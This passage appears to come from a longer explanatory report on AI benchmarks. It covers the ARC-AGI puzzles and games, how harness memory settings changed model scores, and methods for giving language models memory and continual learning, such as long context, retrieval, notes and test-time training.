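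One could give some models a solved problem from one invented domain, give others an unrelated problem of the same length, and test them all in a second invented domain. If the models given the solved problem do better, they have used it. Their answers should change when the relations between the objects change, but not when only the objects' names and appearance do. Psychologists test people in a similar way.

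A harder test would leave out the solved problem and measure whether the model finds a useful method from another field by itself, as mathematicians do when they borrow a technique for a proof. Puzzles that supply an example cannot measure this. People often fail to find such methods, so a model could match them without succeeding every time.

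## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In 2019, Chollet published a set of puzzles along with his definition of intelligence. He thought a system could solve most benchmarks by storing answers, and he meant these puzzles to prevent that. The series now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games. They are the best-known tests of how well a system copes with unfamiliar rules.

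### A new rule for every puzzle

One of the original puzzles shows green lines on a black grid. In the solution, every black area that the lines completely enclose turns yellow, while areas with a gap in their border stay black. The solver has to infer this rule from the examples and get every cell of a new grid right.

Each puzzle has two to six example pairs and its own rule. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* why the puzzles are hard for both main kinds of AI. Programmers of a symbolic system cannot write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is too little data for ordinary deep learning. People find the puzzles much easier because they already have the basic concepts. In tests of ARC-AGI-2, the median human attempt took 2.3 minutes.

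The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others secret. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which the companies' servers receive during the test, and competition entries on a fully private set, without internet access. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable, and public scores are the easiest to inflate because developers can adjust their systems until they solve the public puzzles.

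Chollet did not intend the first version as a test for AGI. Case and Danger describe it as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence and compare it to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that researchers used to try out early image networks.

### From 5% to 96% on the grid puzzles

Language models that answered directly made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Models did better when they wrote programs that a computer checked against the examples. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% this way. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a system that beat this score by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its most promising programs over several rounds. The system's developer still thought language models were "bad at generalizing".

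In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles but not on the test puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It left out puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. That May, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored only 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. The foundation saw the year's main advance as "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

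The rise from 3% to 95.8% therefore took 18 months. Model size alone does not explain it, since models much larger than GPT-3 had failed at ARC-AGI-1 when they answered directly. The successful systems reason at length, write programs or revise their answers, and most learned to do so partly through reinforcement learning. The results fit Amodei's claim that the current recipe works if developers keep improving it. They also fit Chollet's criticism of answering in a single pass.

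Small networks can solve some of the puzzles too. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but it matched Greenblatt's score on ARC-AGI-1 without ever having seen text. Gradient descent therefore does not always need a huge amount of data to find new rules.

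### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026. In one of its 25 public games, called ls20, the player steers a small block through a maze. A symbol in the corner of the screen works as a key, which the player rotates by moving the block over a certain tile. To finish a level, the player has to make the key match the symbol at the exit and get there before running out of moves. Nobody tells the player any of this. Later levels are harder but build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

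At each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model receives a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours, and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to find out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. Unlike a grid puzzle, which supplies all the evidence at once, a game requires the player to choose actions that produce useful evidence.

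The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. Under the rules at launch, the standard for each level was the second-best human result, and the score was the square of the ratio:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The score cannot exceed 100%. If the human standard is 20 actions, a model scores 44% for taking 30 actions and 25% for taking 40. The attempt ends at 100 actions, five times the standard. Later levels count for more, so a model gains little by solving only the first level of each game.

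A score of 100% is therefore well above average human performance. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games. The squaring also makes scores below 100% hard to interpret. A score of 63% could come from a model that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the standard, or from one that plays 63% of the games perfectly and fails the rest.

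At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.3% at a cost of about $5,200. The foundation has since tested most models with its standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it selects. It has tested some with a "provider adapter" as well, which also preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows scores on the semi-private games:

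| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%. By either figure, Fable did better than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness.

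The most widely shared comparison in September was 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that these scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in under two months.

### What carries over between moves

OpenAI had begun to suspect the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers found two causes. First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Second, when the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness cut off the oldest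 part.

The researchers then ran Sol with its reasoning preserved and with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI notes that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its own products.

GPT-6 Astra showed a larger effect on the semi-private games. ARC Prize published scores and total costs for different levels of reasoning effort:

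| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

In the standard harness, less reasoning led to lower scores and higher costs, because the model needed more actions. In the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered, and Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with it set to "none". On games Astra solved at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and was about 3.7 times faster.

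The weights were the same throughout, so much of what had looked like weak reasoning came from the model losing its earlier work and having to redo it. A person would have a similar problem if they forgot their thoughts after every move and had to rely on a few notes.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the adapter changes at least two things and nobody has published Astra's scores with only one of them switched on. The run without reasoning effort suggests that preserved reasoning is not the whole explanation. If the model wrote no hidden reasoning in that run, there was none to preserve, and the high score must have come mainly from the conversation history and how the adapter managed it.

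Some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity rather than missing information, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved and is not training them for a harness that removes it. A fairer test would train two copies of a model, one for each harness, and compare them. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning state that the adapter carries forward, so they cannot tell which information made the difference.

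The size of the effect is uncertain too. Astra did slightly better at high effort than at maximum, so score differences of a point or two in the adapter are probably noise. Because the score squares the ratio of actions, the gap between 62.7% and 98.6% could come from many failed games or from a moderate number of wasted actions in games the model won.

Either way, the results concern memory within one game. A model can get a perfect score with the adapter and still not remember a month later what it learned.

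Chollet accepts such settings if they are general and available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that allowing general settings means companies compete under different conditions, but considers this acceptable if they report settings and costs clearly. Conditions were not perfectly equal under the standard harness either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

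### Writing the rules down as a program

Before OpenAI published its explanation, the foundation had examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures, including "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly notices what an action does but draws the wrong conclusion about how the game works. In ls20, for instance, a player might notice that a tile rotates the symbol but think the aim is to visit every tile.

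Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes this kind of mistake easier to catch. The model first decides which cells form objects and which properties of those objects matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks whether the program reproduces everything that has happened so far, and then uses the program to plan. If the program predicts that a move will open the exit and the exit stays shut, the model has to correct the program.

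On the public games, Schema reached 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and almost 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Sol had scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, so the same weights produced three very different scores. Two features of the test raised Schema's scores. Developers could study the public games while building the harness, and Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score.

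Other developers got similar results with the same idea. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists baseline1, which writes a Python model of each game and plans with it, at 99.0% for $400. It also lists Retrodict at 99.9% for $654. Retrodict records every frame and lets the model act on a hypothesis about the rules only after the hypothesis accounts for the recorded history. A specialised design may not be necessary, however. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for a general-purpose agent toolkit, using the same minimal software that its developers offer to customers.

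These systems resemble the design that Chollet argued for. A network proposes programs, and a computer checks them exactly. But the network writes whole programs itself, whereas he expected it only to narrow down a search among basic operations. The systems also resemble LeCun's planner, except that their world model is written in code rather than learned by predicting video.

### The offline competition of 2026

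Commercial models run in large data centres, and outsiders cannot inspect them. The foundation's competitions on Kaggle, a data science contest website, therefore have much stricter limits. Entries cannot use the internet, so they cannot call a company's model, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 grid puzzles. Leading participants must publish their code.

The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

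Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt a system during the test. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for a paper. Their approach keeps a complete history of what a model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. People can inspect this history, unlike OpenAI's hidden reasoning state.

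*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how one high-scoring system worked. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from Alibaba with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 352 gigabytes, but the permitted graphics cards had 96 gigabytes of memory. Frieder removed some parts of the network, stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the smaller version to imitate the original.

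For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs, and another step compared their solutions and revised them. For the games, each copy tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed, which ideas it had ruled out and which scripts it could reuse. The files remained available when the conversation outgrew the context window.

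The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine. These scores come from the public leaderboards, so the ARC-AGI-3 score does not show that the system was better than Tufa Labs' winning entry. The system was not trained on the test games, so everything it learned about a particular game was in its context or its files. For these games at least, a model can learn new rules without changing its weights. However, one of the selected entries in each contest used weights trained before the test, by reinforcement learning on the system's earlier attempts at such tasks. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results.

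### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot, the system that Case and Danger built, uses no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It scores each program by adding the program's length to the length of the corrections its output needs, and selects the lowest total. Suppose a 40-bit program gets five cells wrong and each correction takes 10 bits, for a total of 90 bits. AlexNot would select a 70-bit program that makes no mistakes over this one, because its total is only 70 bits. A program that listed every cell of the answers would also need no corrections, but it would be far too long.

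AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search. It starts with many candidates, changes them at random and keeps the best. Hand-written routines that recognise basic features, such as objects and symmetry, guide the search. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of the best 2025 entry's cost per puzzle.

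This is better than o3 did in May 2025, although o3 was tested on hidden puzzles and AlexNot's developers could study theirs. The result is good evidence that a system can solve some new puzzles without learning from a large body of data. But human designers supplied the basic concepts, and the best systems built on language models now solve about seven times as many puzzles.

AlexNot did better when combined with NVARC, the winning neural system of 2025. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC had scored about 24% on the previous year's private puzzles, so the symbolic part probably solved some puzzles that the network could not. Case and Danger see their result as an argument for hybrids, which would be cheaper and easier to check, rather than for a return to purely symbolic AI.

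### Whose theory do the results support?

Marcus felt vindicated by the symbolic world models that GPT-6 Astra wrote. He also called the system "pretty impressive" and said that several reports suggested "a genuine advance", in a post that the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. A symbolic world model for ls20 might be two lines long: a certain tile turns the key by 90 degrees, and the exit opens when the key matches the lock. These rules contain variables in Marcus's sense, because they apply wherever the tile and the exit are.

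The evidence that explicit rules help is fairly strong. When Schema required Sol to write and check a program, Sol's score rose far more than when OpenAI only preserved its reasoning, though Schema also changed other parts of the process. The evidence from Astra is weaker, because ARC Prize observed that it wrote symbolic descriptions but nobody has tested whether its score falls when it is prevented from writing them. Astra's result with reasoning effort off raises some doubt about how much it needed them.

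Defenders of scaling can point out that nobody built a symbolic component into Astra. A network trained by gradient descent produced the notation, one token at a time, and developed a different notation for each game. This is further evidence that designers do not have to supply the symbols. But the network's training data included an enormous amount of mathematics and computer code that people wrote, so it did not invent the symbols from nothing.

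Schema is an intermediate case. Its designers told the model to write programs and test them against the record, but the model worked out what to put in them. Astra's later success without such instructions suggests that training can replace at least some of this human guidance.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising the solutions, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argued that even a score of 100% would therefore be irrelevant, because intelligence means facing completely new situations. The same discussion includes a complaint that leading models seem much less adaptable in everyday use than one would expect from their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

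There are some signs of such practice. ARC Prize (2025) noted in its review of the 2025 results that a model's written reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt never mentioned colours. The model's training data must have included the format. This does not mean that the data included the test puzzles, but familiarity with a format and typical rules makes a new puzzle easier.

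Under Chollet's definition, such practice should count against a system, because the definition divides by relevant experience. The ARC scores do not include that correction. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a model needs in a new game, but not how many games it played in training. A person who had practised on a thousand puzzle games would also do well, but that would not show that they learn faster than other people.

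Practice cannot explain everything. Sol's score rose from 13.3% in the standard harness to 95.35% without any change to its weights, so any practice it had was not enough by itself, and the difference came from how it used its abilities. The Kaggle results also include a network with only 76 million parameters, which its developers trained from scratch. According to Faisal, it scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than the 2025 winner. It cannot have relied on knowledge from the web, as large models do, though it may have trained on many artificial puzzles.

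To settle the matter, companies would have to disclose how many ARC-like games they used in training, or train one copy of a model without any. An easier test would use different kinds of games, such as games with sound or games whose rules change halfway through. A model that had learned a general way of investigating unfamiliar systems should score only a little lower on them.

ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and each new version focuses on something earlier ones left out. ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. The puzzles and games in earlier versions are easy for ordinary people, but most people rarely have an idea that nobody has had before, so a model that failed the new test might still be as inventive as most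 people.

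## How memory has been added to language models, and how far it goes

GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games much better when its software kept more of what had happened earlier in the game. A worker needs memory that lasts far longer than a game and helps with tasks that look different from the one in which the worker learned the lesson. Developers have tried several ways of giving language models such a memory, some of which change only the text a model reads, while others change its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts both as continual learning, which it defines as using experience to update the state that an agent's harness stores, the model's weights, or both.

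Suppose an office assistant writes a sales report on Monday from the company's database. The total is too high, and the manager explains that the orders table includes cancelled orders, which don't count as sales. On Friday a colleague asks the assistant to calculate the sales team's bonuses from the same table, but doesn't mention the report or the cancelled orders.

| Mechanism | What the system stores | When | How the model uses it |
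|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The conversation, or a summary of it | During the session | Reads it as input |
| Retrieval | Passages in a searchable store | Whenever someone adds one | Reads the best matches |
| Notes and files | Text the model writes for itself | During or after a task | Opens the file in a later session |
| Memory modules | Values in a small part of the network | While the model reads | In every later pass |
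| Test-time training | Weight changes, often in a small add-on | Before or after a task | In every pass, while the add-on is loaded |
| Retraining | New weights | Every few weeks or months | In every pass |

### Keeping the conversation, or a summary of it

If Monday's conversation is still in the context window on Friday, the assistant has the manager's exact words and the calculation they were about. This is the most faithful kind of memory, but it takes a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The window also has limited space. An assistant that reads and writes 300,000 tokens a day, starting on Monday, would fill a million-token window on Thursday.

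Many agents then compact the conversation into a summary, which may include the fact that the assistant finished the sales report but leave out the cancelled orders. Patel (2025) reports in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary did not include the reason for it. Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

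### Looking things up

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, keeps documents outside the model and adds only a few passages to the prompt. One common method turns the request and every passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Another, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight.

On Friday, a search for "sales team bonuses" might find the company's bonus policy but miss Monday's conversation, which was about a report. A search for "orders table" would find that conversation, but the assistant would run that search only if something prompted it to check for information about the table.

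A memory store can hold lessons as well as documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that condenses users' feedback into short lessons and retrieves them when they seem relevant to a later task. The comparison agent could already search the roughly 700 policy documents that governed its work. With the stronger of two models, adding lessons from users' corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agent evidently learned something from the corrections that it had not learned from the documents, but it still failed about 60% of the time.

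### Notes the model writes for itself

An agent can also keep its own files. On Monday it might write "Sales report: leave out cancelled orders." If it reads this on Friday, it may apply the rule only to reports. It would do better to write that the orders table includes cancelled orders, which do not count as sales. The agent has to choose how general to make the note on Monday, before it knows Friday's task.

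Models can also rely on notes too much. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on these methods, describes giving two models an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The essay predicts that models will get better at this, especially if developers train them to use notes.

A model can forget what it has learned even when its weights are frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One of them, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It improved the model's answers to questions about company finances by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology questions. An agent that never deletes its notes avoids this problem, but it has more notes to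 choose from.

### Context, retrieval and notes compared

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much experience helps leading models. Each of its six tests is a series of related tasks with something to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers such details needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

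They ran each system with and without its memory and calculated:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%. The best system in the study did about that well:

| Type of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent with automatic compaction | 23.9% | 14.6% |
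| Automatic retrieval of stored memories | not tested | 20.2% |
| Notepad the model edits | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Playbook updated after each task | not tested | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with notes than in the one with retrieval, which matched the full conversation with GPT-5.4. Each test series was also only tens of tasks long. Over months of work, the conversation would no longer fit in the context window, and summaries or notes would be harder to avoid.

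A common failure was keeping an early belief after feedback had shown it was wrong. The office assistant would make the same mistake if it still subtracted cancelled orders on Friday after an engineer had removed them from the table on Wednesday, and the bonuses would be too small.

### Memory modules inside the network

Some researchers put the memory in the network itself. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, survey dozens of such designs. One of the best known is Titans, from Google, which adds a small network M that keeps learning while the model reads. The model turns each piece of text into a key k and a value v, and M learns to give the value when it receives the key. In simplified form, each update is:

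new M = (1 − a) × old M − b × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

Here M also stands for the small network's weights, a sets how fast it forgets, and b is the step size. Suppose M has a single weight and gives 2 for a key of 1. The gradient is −0.2 if the correct value is 2.1 and −8 if it is 6, so the more surprising value changes the memory 40 times as much.

The manager's correction would probably leave a strong trace because it contradicted the assistant's assumption that every order in the table counted. But surprise is a poor guide to what will be useful later. A sentence that seems unremarkable on Monday may matter on Friday, a problem that Zhoubian and colleagues list as "delayed relevance". They also warn that a module that keeps training can drift or become unstable.

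The trace also has to last until Friday. The software would have to save the module's weights after Monday's session, and later updates would have to leave enough of the trace intact. If a stayed at 0.001, 37% of the trace would remain after 1,000 updates and almost none after 10,000. Nested Learning, another Google design, updates different modules at different speeds so that slower modules can keep information that faster ones lose. This is similar to the division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex.

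A related method, In-Place TTT, adjusts some of the model's weights while the model reads. In tests on Qwen3-8B, it hardly changed the model's performance, and the researchers reset the weights after every input. This kind of memory helps with one long document but carries nothing over to later inputs.

### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for the problem it is about to solve. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used it on the original ARC puzzles. If a puzzle came with three examples, they hid the answer to each in turn, which gave them three practice problems. They made many more by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. They then trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the network while its original weights stay fixed.

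This raised accuracy up to sixfold compared with models with only ordinary fine-tuning. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. Combined with a system that writes programs, the method reached 61.9%, about the average human score. These were striking results for 2024, but each adapter served a single puzzle, and discarding it returned the model to its old weights.

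In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) kept the adapter from one task to the next and compared it with memory in the context. Their agent, built on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, worked through 109 tasks, such as repairing faulty queries to a company database, in four environments. They scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier, different tasks.

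| | Weights frozen | Weights updated by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts in context | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| Earlier successful attempts in context | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context therefore helped much more than weight updates, and using both added only 2.2 percentage points to the best result. Reinforcement learning raised the average by 1.1 to 6.3 points under all four rules the researchers tried for choosing what to keep in context. The other training method they tried, self-distillation, lowered the average to 27.1% when the agent used it alone.

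The two kinds of memory also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how its tools worked and finished sooner. On the database tasks, it also increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning brought back much of the checking, and the agent still made few unnecessary lookups. The researchers suggest that training can improve how an agent uses the experience in its context.

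Each round of this training used 16 attempts at the same task and an automatic grader. The manager in the example gave one correction and is unlikely to grade 16 versions of the bonuses. To learn from that correction by updating its weights, the assistant would need to turn one sentence into useful practice problems.

### Retraining on new experience

Developers can also collect new documents or records of the model's work, train the model on them and release new weights. If the next release is a month away, something the model is taught on Monday will not be in its weights by Friday. Even after the release, one remark among millions of training examples might have little effect.

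*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a small version of this process. The researchers compared four Wikipedia snapshots taken between November 2025 and February 2026 to find facts that had changed and facts that had not. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 changes at a time and measured its accuracy on both groups with F1, a score from 0 to 1.

One method, SDFT, trains the model on new facts while keeping its outputs close to those of its previous version, but the score for unchanged facts still fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning was the best of the methods that change the weights, but it gained an average of only 1.6 points over the untrained model. Rewriting the instructions with GEPA gave the highest score for changed facts, 0.24, but the score for unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

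SDFT did much better when the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn. It was the only method that left the model at least as good at all three subjects as it was before training. Staying close to its previous version helps a model add skills but seems to make it harder to correct old knowledge that is wrong. All these results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

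Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive, because a set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that DeepSeek-V3 runs best with more than 2,400 requests at once and is more than a hundred times less efficient when it serves a single user. Small adapters would reduce this cost. Sharing one updated model among all customers would avoid it, but could expose everyone to one customer's bad data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if user feedback changed the weights directly, people could easily teach a model to be racist.

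### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 on ten abilities and gave it no points for long-term memory storage. They based the abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 overall, while GPT-4 scored 27 and also got no points for storage.

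Storage consists of associative memory (four points), memory for stories and events (three), and word-for-word memory (three). In a typical test, the tester tells the model to sign formal emails in a certain way, then asks for an email after a week of other work. In another, the tester teaches it a procedure for cleaning up data and later gives it a suitable file. The tester must ask in a new session with external tools switched off, so that a long context window or an internet search can't supply the answer.

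The office assistant would fail such a test if it relied only on Monday's context. It is less clear whether it could pass with a notes file, because the paper's only example of a forbidden tool is internet search. Hendrycks and colleagues do object to retrieval as a substitute for memory, arguing that looking up facts in a database is different from an integrated memory of one's own experience. They suggest an adapter that continually adjusts the weights. But someone who cares only whether the bonuses are right has no reason to give zero points to a correct answer that came from a file.

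The equal weights are also debatable. A system that scored zero for storage and full marks for everything else would get 90%, even though it could not remember yesterday's work. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether such a system would be general at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

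*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores in a way that gives more weight to weaknesses. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average is about 44%, but the geometric mean, which is based on multiplying the scores, is only about 2%, even with a tiny number in place of the zero. The paper reuses the old results, so it provides no evidence about later models.

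### Can notes replace learning on the job?

Patel thinks the lack of continual learning is the main reason large companies do not use language models for more of their work. After more than a hundred hours building tools for the podcast, Patel rated the models of 2025 five out of ten for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The podcast's human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what the audience liked. A model might pick up some of Patel's preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

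Patel likens a model's notes to a way of teaching the saxophone in which each beginner reads the advice left by earlier ones, tries to play, fails and adds more advice for the next. Patel argues that no amount of advice would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. In August 2026 Patel used the same example to argue that models cannot do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass files from one session to the next.

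The comparison somewhat understates what language models can do, because every student in the example is a beginner, while a model starts each session with all the skills in its weights. For much office work, the model is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and needs notes on the arrangements. The rule about cancelled orders is like those notes, since the assistant can already query a database and calculate a bonus.

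The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* therefore predicts that notes, summaries and long context will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. This is close to Amodei's view of in-context learning. Other critics of Patel reply that ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning could probably handle his podcast tasks, and that agents often fail for reasons unrelated to learning on the job.

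Patel's question to Amodei about training models to use office software came from an earlier argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) that such training would make little sense if companies were close to a system that learns as people do. This argument is weaker than it seems, because training a model in advance means that millions of copies do not each have to learn the same thing. People go to school for a similar reason, even though they can learn at work.

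### What notes leave out

Patel's experience with editing is a better example than the saxophone. Telling a model what was wrong with its writing did not help much, but when Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model the new version, its next suggestions improved. The model had learned from an example something hard to state as a rule, which a summary of the session would probably have lost.

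An assistant could save the examples themselves. This is close to what worked best in the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, who put complete records of earlier attempts in the context. But the context window limits how many examples the assistant can read at once. If an editor revises five transcripts a week, each 15,000 tokens long, the originals and revised versions add up to 150,000 tokens a week and would fill a million-token window in less than seven weeks. After that, the assistant has to choose which examples to read for each task.

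Examples may also not be enough when the useful pattern is weak and spread over many cases. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this by having a model use companies' annual reports to predict whether their share prices would rise or fall in the 30 days after each report. Training on one year after another with SDFT, which changes the weights, raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to about 62%. Prompt-based methods got worse on later years. GEPA had filled the instructions with general advice about financial analysis, which did not help.

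This is some evidence that weights can hold patterns that instructions do not capture. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it performed near chance. As training went on, fewer later years remained for testing. A model that mostly predicted "up" could also have done well in a rising market.

### What would show that weights must change

The theorems on chain of thought imply that a network with fixed weights, given enough steps, could run a learning algorithm and save the results in a file. So in principle, no experiment could show that every kind of learning requires changing the weights. In practice, though, learning this way may be too slow, expensive or unreliable for real work.

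A good test would give two copies of a model the same job for several months, with the same feedback. One copy would keep its conversations, examples and notes, and the other would also update its weights. Developers would first need to train both to use their memory well, because a model with no practice in keeping notes might fail for that reason alone. The results would strongly support Patel's view if the second copy kept improving after the first stopped, and if a larger context window and better retrieval did not let the first catch up.

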